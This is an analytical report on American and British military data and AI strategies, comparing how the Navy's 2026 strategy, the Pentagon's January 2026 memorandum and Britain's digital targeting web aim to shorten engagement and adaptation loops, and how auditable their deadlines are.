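# Department-wide military AI strategies and the data-to-decision loops they aim to speed up

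## What these strategies are and which loops they try to shorten

A department-wide military AI strategy is a document in which a defence ministry, or one of the military departments under it, sets out how all its forces and offices will use data and AI. The main aim of the American strategies is to shorten the time between collecting information and acting on it. The clearest example is the seven-page *Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence*, issued in July 2026 by the Department of the Navy, which runs both the US Navy and the Marine Corps. Acting Secretary Hung Cao signed it after more than a year of work led by the department's chief data and AI officer, according to the U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026), and it took effect immediately.

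The document argues that an organisation that only fields fixed equipment is at a serious disadvantage against one that keeps learning, and that over a long conflict "the force that learns and adapts faster will dominate its enemy". The passage appears in GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO*, an interview with the Navy's technology chief, Justin Fanelli. Cao ties the claim to recent fighting in his foreword, recalling that American naval forces beat off hundreds of drones and missiles from Iran and its proxies this year and had to adapt while they did so, as DefenseScoop reported in *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026).

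*The Quick and the Dead*, a Hudson Institute report by Clark, Crone and Patt, gives the fuller argument. Cloud computing, AI, digital manufacturing and cheap sensors are on sale everywhere, so the advantage of owning them fades as others buy them too, as happened with the guided weapons the United States used so successfully in the 1991 Gulf War. The report compares the present with the nineteenth century, when every sizeable power had railways but only Prussia built the organisation to concentrate armies with them faster than its opponents could react. It argues that the lasting advantage now goes to whoever first builds a system for turning combat data into new tactics and software. One historical parallel is weak support for a forecast about the next war, and most of the report's other evidence comes from Ukraine.

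### Strategies, orders, doctrine and programmes

The United States has a few such documents, with the department-wide strategy at the top. The Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy on 9 January as a memorandum from the Secretary to senior Pentagon leaders, the combatant commanders and the agency directors. "Department of War" is the administration's name for the Department of Defense. A formal change of name needs an act of Congress, and the Department of the Air Force's *DAF Data Strategy* still uses "Department of Defense" and treats the newer name as colloquial.

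The military departments and some individual services also write their own strategies under the ministry's. The Department of the Air Force (DAF) released a data strategy and an AI strategy on 20 April 2026 (*DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*). The *DAF AI Strategy* cites the ministry's AI strategy as one source of its authority. The Marine Corps published the *United States Marine Corps Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in 2024, two years before the Department of the Navy finished its own, so Marines are now covered by three AI strategies, from the ministry, their department and their service.

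A strategy sets aims for the people who write orders, revise doctrine and run programmes, and it does little until they act. The Department of Defense's *DoD Data Strategy* (2020) acknowledges this by telling each component to write a measurable implementation plan. A directive, by contrast, creates offices and assigns duties. One U.S. Marine Corps order, for instance, made the deputy commandant for information the service's lead for data and AI and set up a Service Data Office. Doctrine teaches forces how to fight, as the Marine Corps manual *Warfighting* does. A programme builds or buys something particular, as the Navy's Project Overmatch does with the data links between its forces.

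The newest American strategy documents also give orders. In the January 2026 memorandum, the Secretary gave components 30 days to name at least three "fast-follow" projects, as the law firm Holland & Knight noted in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Cao put more than a dozen instructions into the Navy strategy, many with deadlines. The deadlines make these documents easier to audit than the usual vision statement, since each one is either met or missed.

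### Boyd's loop, the kill chain and decision advantage

Much of the vocabulary comes from John Boyd (1927–1997), an American fighter pilot who wrote the first manual on jet air combat. After he retired in 1975, he spent two decades on a set of briefings about conflict, which Air University Press published as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018). Their best-known idea is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). A pilot sees another aircraft, works out what it means using his training and experience, chooses a manoeuvre and flies it. He then observes the result, and the loop starts again.

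Boyd's favourite illustration was the American F-86 Sabre against the Soviet-built MiG-15 over Korea. The Sabre's bubble canopy let its pilot see more, and its hydraulic controls let him turn a decision into a manoeuvre sooner. In one briefing, which From Balloons to Drones' *The Korean War and the OODA Loop* examines, Boyd put the Sabre's kill ratio at about eleven to one. He thought the advantage went beyond shooting first. The slower pilot keeps reacting to a situation that has already changed, so his understanding of the fight gets less accurate with each cycle, until he overreacts or underreacts. Boyd called this getting inside the adversary's loop.

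The kill chain is a six-step procedure for striking a target. A staff finds a possible target, fixes its position, tracks it as it moves, targets it (chooses a weapon and gets approval to use it), engages it and assesses the result. Each handover can add delay. In a recent demonstration, an Army special forces group passed targeting data from a commercial network, across classification levels and through an Army division's systems, to a Marine rocket launcher. The Marines told DVIDS, the US military's media service, that sharing the rocket's flight path digitally had cut the time they needed to clear the airspace by up to 80% (*Closing the Sensor-to-Shooter Gap, One Dynamis Serial at a Time*). Some planners now want to replace the chain with a "kill web", which *Mosaic Warfare In Ukraine* describes as several parallel routes from sensor to weapon, so that a force can lose one link and keep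 firing.

The benefit these strategies seek is usually called "decision advantage". The Pentagon's 2023 *DOD Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* uses the phrase in its subtitle and promises leaders better decisions as well as faster ones. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*, give the traditional sense as doing the four OODA steps more skilfully and rapidly than an adversary. Watson, in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, adds that a force must decide faster without losing control. The phrase can therefore cover quality, speed and control together. Speed is much the easiest of these to measure, and it tends to get the most emphasis. The Marine Corps strategy of 2024, for example, promised to cut minutes to seconds "across a myriad of functions".

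### Two loops under one name

Two quite different things go by the name of "the loop", and most of the confusion in this field comes from running them together.

The engagement loop runs from a detection to a decision on whether and how to act against a target. It lasts seconds to hours, and Watson describes AI shortening it from hours to minutes and then to seconds. The Marine rocket demonstration is an example.

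The adaptation loop runs from collecting data to fielding a changed model, software version or tactic, and takes days to months. Ukraine's naval drones are the usual example. Teams of operators and engineers used the telemetry from each attack to alter hulls, payloads and onboard autonomy before the next one. Clark and colleagues write that a small force kept the Black Sea Fleet out of open water and destroyed ships inside defended ports by adapting faster than Russia could respond.

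Estimates of how fast this loop runs in Ukraine vary. Stuart Wagner, then the Navy's chief data and AI officer, put the cycle of measure and countermeasure at under 24 hours, usually through an overnight software update, as Breaking Defense reported in *New Navy-Marine AI and data strategy coming this fall* (2025). Clark and colleagues estimate weeks, and the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, also cites analysts who say the development cycle takes a few weeks. Both estimates may well be right, because a programmer can change a radio's frequency plan overnight, while a new airframe or warhead needs parts and trials. But Wagner gave his figure in a speech to support a strategy he was drafting, so it is best read as the fast end of the range.

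Clark and colleagues argue that lasting advantage comes from producing the next change and getting it to the whole force before the enemy has answered the last one. It does not depend on faster decisions within an engagement, because a brilliant decision in one fight helps only the unit that made it, and an enemy countermeasure can cancel that benefit at once. Without the means to make and spread changes this quickly, they argue, AI speeds up thinking but leaves the same bottlenecks in place.

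The loops also fail differently. A mistake in the engagement loop can put a missile into the wrong building within minutes, while one in the adaptation loop goes out to every ship with the next update and may go unnoticed until the affected system is needed.

Navy officials nevertheless use Boyd's term for both. Wagner called the aim of the coming strategy "a digital OODA loop", meaning the speed at which the Navy learns. Fanelli, talking about the finished strategy, asked whether the Navy could get the OODA loop down to "infinitesimally small numbers". That goal is sensible for a process such as routing a message, but it makes little sense for learning, because the enemy has to do something before anyone can learn from it.

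The word "effect" further obscures the difference. In military usage an effect is the result of an action, and the Navy's Bits2Effects Cycle, a five-stage path from raw data to use in the field, counts software updates, new tactics and automated capabilities among its effects. Suppose a destroyer's radar records a drone flying an unfamiliar path. Shooting the drone down two minutes later is an effect, and so is a radar software update that engineers write using the recording and deliver to the fleet three weeks later. The strategy's main measure, Mean Time to Effect, covers any concrete response or adaptation, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The average for this drone would be about ten and a half days, which is far from both response times.

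### The dispute over speed

In his foreword, which MeriTalk quotes in *Navy Strategy Outlines Roadmap to Weaponize Data, AI*, Cao calls speed "the decisive variable in maintaining dominance". This view has some support in Boyd's slides, where he wrote that to win, "we should operate at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries".

Another of Boyd's slides sets the aim of compressing one's own time and stretching out the adversary's, so tempo is relative. Of the four steps, he called orientation "the most important part of the OODA loop", because a person's heritage, culture and experience shape what he notices, decides and does. Someone who misreads the situation gains nothing by going through the loop faster. One of Boyd's examples, taken from the historian Martin van Creveld, is the Israeli general Yeshayahu Gavish, who spent part of his time in the June 1967 war listening in on his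 subordinates' radio networks. By his own account, he once caught an "entirely false" impression of the battle forming at another headquarters. A faster reporting system would not have caught the error, because the report itself was wrong.

Grant Hammond, who edited Boyd's briefings, adds that for Boyd rapidity included knowing when to slow down, and that Boyd never drew the circle of four arrows now used to represent his theory. Boyd's own sketch, from 1995, has a tangle of feedback lines and labels the decision "hypothesis" and the action "test". It looks much more like the adaptation loop than a race to shoot first.

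The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS, 2025) interprets Boyd as finding the real advantage in disrupting the adversary's orientation, not in speed alone. In *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy*, Greenwood and Hoffman, two retired Marine officers who admire Boyd, insist on "relative tempo vice just acting faster". They concede that he was not a professional historian and chose his cases with some bias, but they dismiss one critic's charge that he misread history fraudulently as hyperbole. They also doubt that strategy is mainly about fast decisions, arguing that it is the work of groups and that the hard part is finding the right problem.

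Others think the OODA loop applies poorly outside air combat. Cavanaugh (2021), in *The Weakness of OODA*, considers it a good idea that soldiers apply too liberally, so they aim for speed and stop seeing other options. *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, from NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, warns that a commander who cycles so fast that his loop loses touch with the enemy's may do worse than one who waits for the best moment. It is also unclear whether a model of two pilots still works when many people run loops at different speeds.

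These objections apply most strongly to the engagement loop, where AI may make them stronger still. White (2026), on the Army War College's War Room site, warns that automation is reducing Boyd's loop to a line, "Predict-Act", without the reflective steps in the middle, and that deception and runaway crises are the likely results.

The claim about the adaptation loop holds up better in the dispute, provided it is put in relative terms. LSE IDEAS (2026), the foreign-policy think tank of the London School of Economics, published a version of this claim in an argument for Ukraine's separate drone branch, saying that the winner is the side whose innovation cycle is shorter than the enemy's adaptation cycle. If one side fields a new trick every 21 days and the enemy needs 7 days to counter each, the first side has a working trick a third of the time. Doubling its pace raises that share to two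 thirds. So does keeping the same pace but making the enemy take 14 days, by hiding how the trick works or jamming the enemy's sensors. Once its own cycle is as short as the enemy's, it always has a working trick, and on this crude model further speed adds nothing.

The arithmetic is based on a single enemy who learns alone, which may be out of date. *Adaptation War* (2025), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, warns of a bloc of adversaries that share lessons, so that when one learns, all of them can. A tactic that the Navy perfects against Iranian drones may then lose much of its effect before the Navy uses it against anyone else.

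It also assumes a war long enough for several cycles, as the Navy does when it writes of protracted conflict. In 2025, Wagner was worried about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2027. If such a war lasted a month, a three-week loop would finish only once, and most of the learning would have to happen beforehand, on peacetime data.

The lessons also have to be right. Small Wars Journal's *Success-Induced Orientation Collapse* (2026) opens with a unit whose first strikes succeed. The system finds patterns and the analysts confirm them, but the risk that everyone is acting on an outdated picture of the enemy grows as the cycle speeds up. Early success makes this hard to spot because the numbers all look good for a while.

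## Writing the strategy: what it must decide

Anyone drafting a strategy to speed up these loops must first decide whether the document will set out a vision or give dated orders, whether a central office or the services will run the work, and whether to focus first on data or models. They must also decide who sees the progress reports, how much risk is acceptable and whose budget will fund the work. The Pentagon has issued four department-wide strategies since 2018 and changed some of these decisions each time.

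### Data first or models first

The first AI strategy, in 2018, prioritised central infrastructure. It was an annex to the National Defense Strategy and relied on a Joint AI Center in the Secretary's office, according to CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy. The centre would build shared tools and standards so that each programme did not have to start from nothing.

Two years later, in the foreword to its 2020 data strategy, the Department of Defense argued that AI, automation and faster networks would succeed only with a large and secure flow of data from sensors, weapons platforms and outside sources. The strategy has eight principles and makes it every leader's job to "treat data as a weapon system", according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *New DoD Data Strategy Issued*. The idea behind the Navy's talk of weaponising data therefore goes back at least to 2020. *Official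 Explains DOD Data Strategy* (Vergun, 2021) reports that David Spirk, then the Pentagon's chief data officer, put fighting first among the strategy's three areas, ahead of support for senior leaders' decisions and business analytics.

The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) covers data and AI together. It shows the department's needs as a pyramid with quality data at the base, and includes an appendix on quality data. The pyramid implies that an office with messy records should clean them up before it buys a model, which also gives a cautious manager a respectable reason to wait.

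Secretary Pete Hegseth removed that reason in his January 2026 memorandum. The memorandum gives detailed orders on access to data but none on its quality, because he considers two decades of combat data an advantage the United States already has and only needs to unlock. His urgency is about models. He wrote that commercial laboratories were improving them so fast that the department could not keep using versions "that are months or years old", and he wanted new ones in use within 30 days of public release.

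Which order is better depends on the job. A general model can summarise a maintenance manual from untidy files, but it cannot recognise the radar signature of a new enemy drone unless somebody has recorded and labelled examples. The second kind of job matters most to the adaptation loop. The Air Force still cites the 2023 strategy as an authority for its own AI strategy. However, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) to bring all existing AI policy into line with his memorandum, so the memorandum should take precedence where it conflicts with the 2023 strategy.

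### Seven projects and a six-month deadline

The department issued the memorandum and two others together on 9 January, according to Holland & Knight. The memorandum centres on seven "Pace-Setting Projects", which Hegseth wanted to set the new standard for getting things done.

Three of the seven projects concern fighting. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to help commanders with work ranging from planning a campaign to executing a kill chain. Ender's Foundry speeds up simulation. Two more projects fall under intelligence. Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence about an enemy's equipment into weapons "in hours not years". Project Grant is about deterrence, but the memorandum describes it so vaguely ("dynamic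 pressure with interpretable results") that it is hard to tell what would count as failure. The last two serve the whole organisation. GenAI.mil gives commercial AI models to three million military and civilian staff, and Enterprise Agents works out how to use AI agents in office work.

The projects serve different loops. Agent Network mostly serves the engagement loop, while Swarm Forge, Open Arsenal and Ender's Foundry serve adaptation. Hegseth set the same requirements and timetable for all of them. Each project had to have a single accountable leader and a sponsoring organisation, show its progress every month to the Deputy Secretary and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and hold a first demonstration within six months, by 9 July 2026. The users who would eventually take over the product had to give the demonstration themselves.

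There is public evidence of activity on five of the seven. GenAI.mil launched in December 2025, a month before the memorandum, and Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, described it in May as already rolled out, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). But its first model, Google's Gemini, handled only sensitive unclassified data, and the memorandum had called for models at every level of classification. For Swarm Forge, the CDAO chose 25 companies from a record 133 submissions for an event in Florida from 22 to 26 June, where some would demonstrate their systems and others would only watch. *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) lists the companies. The Pentagon unveiled Agent Network on 25 June (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*), and said in its announcement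 that testing and operational evaluation were still to come. The CDAO also backed a hackathon with the Navy in San Diego from 16 to 19 June to support Open Arsenal and Enterprise Agents.

Four of the five projects were active in the last month before the deadline, probably in part because of it. But a launch or a hackathon shows less than a demonstration by the eventual users. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an account of the July demonstrations as a group, or anything comparable for Ender's Foundry and Project Grant. Some of this work may be classified, and the monthly reports, which go to two officials inside the Pentagon, may well show that every project met its date.

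The promise of single accountable leaders is also hard to check from outside. The CDAO publicly names a deputy for each of three areas (warfighting, intelligence and enterprise), one of them acting, and says that Mapes oversees all seven projects. Those areas match the three portfolios that Cameron Stanley, the office's chief, described in GovConWire's *War Dept Shifting From AI Strategic Enablement to Delivery Focus, Says CDAO*. Each project may also have its own leader, but a member of Congress who wanted to summon the person responsible for Open Arsenal would not find the name in these sources.

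### Central office or services

Hegseth centralised control over data but left experiments to small competing teams. His memorandum lets the CDAO order the release of data to cleared users across the department, and one of its headings ranks competition above "Centralized Planning". Each service chief and combatant commander had 30 days to appoint someone to lead the integration of AI and work with the CDAO on new ways of fighting.

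The CDAO's place in the hierarchy changed too. It used to stand alone and deal largely with policy, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DOW Restructures AI Enterprise to Accelerate Battlefield Innovation*. It is now one of six innovation organisations under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*, Mike Brown, who once ran another of the six, the Defense Innovation Unit, said the old arrangement had become confusing and that grouping the organisations made sense. Stanley said the department's purchasing system suits aircraft carriers that take ten years, and that his office can now work with its sister organisations to get a prototype out in months.

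The drawback is that Michael is one of the two officials who receive the monthly progress reports, and the office that tracks the projects works for him. The Deputy Secretary is therefore the only recipient who does not also manage the people whose work is under review. This arrangement is ordinary for programme management but poorly suited to auditing.

The services have made their own choices. In the Air Force, "mission owners", the officials in charge of a functional area, decide how to use AI within it, while the department's own data and AI office builds shared infrastructure. The Navy centralises more. It is creating one authoritative registry of AI products and merging duplicate data services into common ones, through an initiative called "Cattle Drive", but it wants risk decisions made at the lowest possible level.

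### Vision or dated orders

The Department of the Air Force (2026) released an eleven-page AI strategy alongside its data strategy. The department says the AI strategy covers the "what" and "why" of adopting AI, and promises a separate implementation plan for the "how". The strategy names five mission areas: decisions in combat, maintenance and supply, office work, training, and research. It also lists five building blocks, such as data infrastructure and a trained workforce. The chapters on vision and infrastructure contain no dated tasks, and the rules on who may decide what are left to later guidance.

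There is a case for writing a strategy this way. A broad vision can stay useful for years after a list of deadlines would have gone out of date, and the people who know an aircraft maintenance depot can schedule its work better than headquarters can. But until the implementation plan appears, no one in the Air Force has a deadline to meet under the strategy.

The Navy put its dates in the strategy. The seven-page document has six goals: get promising AI projects into full use, make data ready, improve infrastructure, streamline governance, build a skilled workforce and strengthen partnerships. The main instructions that MeriTalk, DefenseScoop and GovCIO Media & Research reported under these goals are the following.

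| Due by | Tasks |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 (first quarter of fiscal 2027) | Bring in at least five AI capabilities and enabling technologies; begin deploying generative AI aboard ships; turn the AI inventory into the official registry; start quarterly hackathons; write a roadmap for data catalogues; pilot a service for managing the interfaces between programs; set up an AI War Council; have a new Data and AI Adaptation Team start reporting on priority cycles; write a training and staffing plan |
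| 31 March 2027 | Deliver automated security classification; connect operational systems and sensors in one data ecosystem and demonstrate telemetry from the field |
| 30 September 2027 | Merge duplicate data and analytics services |
| 30 September 2029 | Double the number of qualified data engineers, data scientists and AI and machine learning engineers |

Nine tasks are due on the last day of 2026. At most two of them, the five capabilities and the shipboard AI, would give sailors and Marines anything new to use. The other seven produce a council, a team's first reports, a list, two plans, a pilot and a series of events, and a competent headquarters could finish all of those on time without any noticeable change for ships' crews. Deadlines tend to push a strategy toward tasks like these, because officials prefer to promise things they control.

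The order of the dates is also odd. The Navy presents its five stages as a sequence in which each depends on the one before. Yet the AI capabilities are due in December, three months before the automated classification that should help release data for them, and the December task on data catalogues is only a roadmap. The schedule therefore puts models first, which may be sensible for general-purpose assistants that help a crew with paperwork or planning, but is the wrong order for a model that has to learn from the ship's own sensors.

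In early December 2026, with less than four weeks to go, the Navy does not appear to have published which of the nine tasks it has finished. According to DefenseScoop, its chief data and AI officer must maintain a "data and AI roadmap" to make progress transparent, which would be the natural place to list finished tasks.

A different problem with the specialist target is that the published accounts give no starting number. Doubling by September 2029 means growing by about 24% a year from the summer of 2026, before replacing anyone who leaves. If the Navy has 500 specialists now and loses a tenth of its specialists each year, it needs roughly 730 new ones to reach 1,000. It can meet part of the target by retraining and reclassifying current staff, since the target counts those who are "qualified". That could be a good approach, but an auditor would want "qualified" defined before anyone starts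 counting.

Even the date of the document is uncertain. MeriTalk says the Navy released it on 15 June. The U.S. Navy announced the approval on 14 July without saying when it was signed, and DefenseScoop reports that the public release came that day. Cao may have signed in June and published a month later, or MeriTalk may have the wrong month. *Navy develops strategy to weaponize data, AI* (Barrett, 2026) describes the text as a memorandum and links to the Navy chief information officer's page presenting it. The exact date matters little because the Navy counts its deadlines in fiscal quarters. Hegseth counted his in days from the date on his memorandum, so a month's doubt there would make it impossible to say whether anyone had met a 30-day order.

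Whatever its exact signing date, the strategy came at least six months later than Wagner had promised. Breaking Defense reported that in August 2025 he promised it for that autumn, and ExecutiveGov later reported that he expected a signature "in the next month or so". By the time it came out, Ciro Lopez was acting data and AI chief, and the chief information officer and the Secretary who signed it were also acting. Someone other than the officials who set the December tasks may have to answer for them.

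### The Marine Corps and the Army

The Navy department's strategy calls for large language models and AI agents that run aboard warships and with Marine expeditionary units, even when the enemy has cut communications, according to The Decoder. A Marine commander has to fit the Corps' own 2024 strategy to these and other later orders with set dates from two levels above.

The Army's nearest equivalent is more scattered. Its data plan dates from 2022. The most specific instruction came from Hegseth, who in April 2025 told the Army to have AI-driven command and control in its theatre, corps and division headquarters by 2027. The Army is now testing AI in a system called Next Generation Command and Control. Hegseth's instruction sets a deadline for one kind of work, mostly on the engagement side, and leaves staffing and the adaptation loop to other documents.

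### Who accepts the risk and who pays

Hegseth told officials to weigh risk trade-offs "as if we were at war", and the Navy adopted his view that moving too slowly is the greater danger. The Air Force was more guarded and promised to match the pace of innovation "with rigorous security". Neither attitude to risk settles who signs off when something might go wrong. The Navy assigns that decision to the lowest possible level, and the person closest to a system does usually understand it best. But that person also has to meet the deadline, and a bad update would do harm well beyond their own unit.

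Earlier strategies had an office for such concerns. The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020 and a responsible AI strategy in 2022. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that the office in charge of responsible use had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Hegseth's memorandum had come out only a month earlier, so it can hardly have caused most of the vacancies. But it did change what "responsible AI" covers. Under that heading, Hegseth addressed ideological bias in models and suppliers' limits on lawful military use, and did not mention the 2020 principles.

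The memorandum lists funding sources but gives no amounts. The money comes from the services' existing AI programmes, the tax and spending law that Congress passed in 2025, and a "Joint Acceleration Reserve" that the Pentagon withholds from other budgets. Hegseth wanted later funding to depend mainly on measures of how much people use a system and what difference it makes to the mission. Exercises that make no real use of AI face a budget review. The Air Force plans to request funding for its common AI needs through the normal budget process, which is slower but leaves a record that Congress can follow. The Navy hopes that efficiencies will free money for other priorities.

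Tying budgets to usage gives every project team a reason to get people to log in, and the public usage figures are already difficult to interpret. The Decoder reported that GenAI.mil had 1.5 million daily users in June, up from 80,000 at its launch. In September, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, Stanley said that up to 2 million people used it each week and that 80,000 people in the whole department had used AI before the platform existed. That is the same number The Decoder gave for the platform's users at launch. The weekly figure would be about two thirds of all staff, which is impressive, but neither it nor the daily figure measures whether plans got better or repairs got quicker.

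### A checklist for auditors

Five questions are usually enough to tell whether an outsider could hold a department to its strategy. These questions cannot be applied to the Air Force's AI strategy until its implementation plan exists, because the first is about dates. The other two recent texts do better.

| Question | January 2026 memorandum | Navy strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Does each task have a date? | Many do, in days from 9 January | Many do, by fiscal quarter |
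| Could a stranger tell that it is done? | Yes for appointments and lists of projects; hardly for Project Grant | Yes for councils, plans and the five capabilities; the doubling needs a starting number |
| Does a named person or office answer for it? | Offices do for the orders; for the projects, public names stop at portfolio level | The data and AI chief for the roadmap and the Adaptation Team for performance reports; less clear for the rest |
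| Can anyone outside see the result? | Monthly reports go to two senior officials | Performance reports start by December 2026, with no public tally so far |
| Does failure cost anything? | Poor metrics can cost a project its funding | The Navy has announced no penalty |

Some deadlines are not in the memorandum. It orders the CDAO to create metrics for how fast it fields AI but doesn't say when they are due. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* records that Hegseth gave Stanley's team 30 days in a speech three days later, so an auditor who had only the memorandum would not know about the deadline.

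Congress can fill part of the gap at hearings. In May 2026, two months before the demonstrations were due, Stanley described his office's work to a House subcommittee (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). The next useful time to ask is January 2027, when a legislator could request nine specific things from the Navy, along with the number of qualified specialists it had on the day Cao signed.

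## How strategies outside the United States make the same choices

Like the Pentagon, defence ministries elsewhere must decide who owns the work, which tasks get dates, how much speed to promise and which checks to keep. Britain is the closest comparison with the US Navy. It has set a budget and target dates for a system meant to shorten the engagement loop, and its Parliament and think tanks publish a good deal about the work. NATO has agreed on shared principles and bought an American system, while China publishes its ambitions with very little detail.

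### Britain's move from principles to a targeting web

Britain started with principles. The Ministry of Defence published its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) alongside an ethics policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), which committed the department to exploiting AI comprehensively while following five ethical principles. The policy also told staff to consider bias, unpredictability and human control. In 2024 the ministry added a rulebook, JSP 936, as its main framework for adopting AI safely. In *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), it assessed how far it had put responsible practice in place, but left out the wider effects of adopting AI.

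The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 changed the emphasis. The government accepted all 62 of its recommendations, including one for a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors, "deciders" and "effectors" (weapons and other means of acting on a target, such as jammers). The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a Royal Navy ship detects drones heading for a British base on an island and destroys some of them. The ship's data goes automatically to a headquarters, where people confirm the threat and order a nearby RAF jet to shoot down the rest, while the base prepares its own air defences.

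Cyber & Specialist Operations Command, a military command, and the National Armaments Director Group, which buys equipment, jointly lead the web. A third body, Defence Digital, runs the Digital Backbone of networks and cloud services that the web depends on. POST describes the backbone as behind schedule. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, recommends in *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* that the web's leaders get more authority over budgets and delivery. This suggests that they cannot yet make the army, navy and air force follow their decisions.

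### British dates and money

The Ministry of Defence promised a first version of the web, or "minimum viable product", in 2026 and the web itself in 2027. Its leaders want British forces to target faster and on a larger scale by 2030. *The Defence Investment Plan*, which the ministry published on 30 June 2026, puts full operating capability between 2030 and 2035.

It is hard to say what would count as meeting the first two deadlines. In *Military Intelligence*, a written answer to an MP, the minister Pollard (2026) outlined the 2026 version as the digitisation of selected targeting processes. According to Rozouvan (2026), in *UK DIP 2026*, an air vice-marshal told the defence publisher Janes in March that British commandos had tested a first version in Norway and that an "incremental uplift" would follow by the end of the year. Almost any working improvement would fit either description.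 In October 2025, RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* noted that nobody had defined the outcome that would satisfy the 2027 promise. Flexibility helps when the technology changes every few months, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the job is done. As of early December 2026, the ministry does not appear to have announced delivery of the first version.

RUSI judged in November 2026 that the web had strong foundations but gaps in carrying out its ambitions. It asked the ministry to publish the technical architecture and standards, run trials at a realistic scale and give clearer signals about future spending. Companies building sensors need the standards to know what their sensors must connect to. Fujitsu, Leonardo, Systematic and Thales supported RUSI's project on the web, and companies like these would benefit from clearer spending signals. RUSI says it keeps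 its independence, and the request for published standards would be sensible whoever paid for the research.

The investment plan allots £1.8 billion to the targeting web and £5.5 billion to the Digital Backbone over the four financial years to 2029/30. Only £740 million of the £1.8 billion appears in the plan's list of major investments for the web, under headings such as imagery analysis and a secret-level cloud. The plan's summary table gives £7.5 billion for the web and backbone together, about £200 million more than the sum of the two figures.

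The plan also lists £420 million to improve the backbone's connectivity and replace fragmented networks. In response to a question in July, a minister said in the Ministry of Defence's *Military Intelligence* (2026) that the money is for four urgent measures on cyber security, encryption and the gateways between networks. These measures protect existing connections more than they add new ones, though they may be the right things to buy first.

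Most of the money comes between 2030 and 2035, when the ministry plans to spend at least £17 billion on the web and backbone, or about £3.4 billion a year compared with £1.8 billion a year now. The web will reach full capability only if a future government finds that money.

### A letter with one deadline

Britain's nearest equivalent to Pete Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum is the Ministry of Defence's open letter to staff, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026). John Healey, then Defence Secretary, signed it in June with the chief of the defence staff and three other senior leaders. They wrote that Britain would lose its operational advantage unless it adopted AI faster than its adversaries, and listed 22 actions. The only action with a time limit is that staff should take up existing AI training within a year. The others include a shared network of data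 at every level of classification and a plan for updating doctrine from exercise results.

The British ministry's leaders promised to say "what we will do, by when" in a new Defence Strategic Approach to AI, followed by an implementation plan from each part of the department. The US Air Force also left the "how" for later. The ministry does not appear to have published the new approach by early December. Healey has since become Chancellor of the Exchequer, so he no longer runs the department, although he now has a large say in its budget.

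The Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, or Taskforce RAID, has the tightest timetable in the programme and reports directly to the chief of the defence staff. It has £100 million over four years to work on four problems: fusing intelligence, operating under jamming, automating planning and running drone swarms. Its sprints last six to nine months, up to three months longer than Hegseth gave his project leaders. If the first sprint began at the launch in June 2026, results should arrive between December 2026 and March 2027.

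### What Britain promises on speed

The boldest claims are about Asgard, the British Army's digital system for finding and striking targets and one of the main contributors to the web. General Roly Walker, the head of the Army, said in 2025 that Asgard would help the Army decide twice as fast. In 2026 he said this was wrong, because a corps headquarters could now finish a planning cycle in one hour that once took 72, according to Digi24's *Un moment «tanc versus cal» al secolului nostru*. He added that a corps could strike up to ten times as many targets a day, limited only by its ammunition.

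Walker, who heads the service that uses the system, gave the one-hour figure in a speech and did not say whether the quicker plans were as good as the old ones. If he is right about ammunition, faster targeting has moved the bottleneck from headquarters planning to ammunition supply, and planning faster still would add little until factories caught up.

Walker also said that Asgard changes every 8 to 12 weeks. This claim about the adaptation loop deserves more attention than the 72 hours, because there are reasons to think that lasting advantage comes from adaptation. That pace is quick for a peacetime army but slower than the few weeks that analysts estimate for Ukraine.

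Britain has also made a data-first decision. On 24 August 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed a deal that made Britain the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs. The collection holds daylight and thermal drone footage with more than 6 million detections of objects such as tanks, infantry and Shahed drones. The Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms* announced a competition that will initially let up to 12 British companies train models on it. The data is valuable for land warfare, but it will help much less with hunting submarines in the North Atlantic, which the ministry also names as a task for swarms, because the footage contains no recordings of submarine sounds.

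### What Britain says about human control

In *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), the Ministry of Defence told potential suppliers to "assume automation; prove trust". This means designing for machine speed while building in explanations of each output and a log that nobody can alter. The ministry also wants an auditable record of how a decision was made, which would help anyone investigating a wrong strike.

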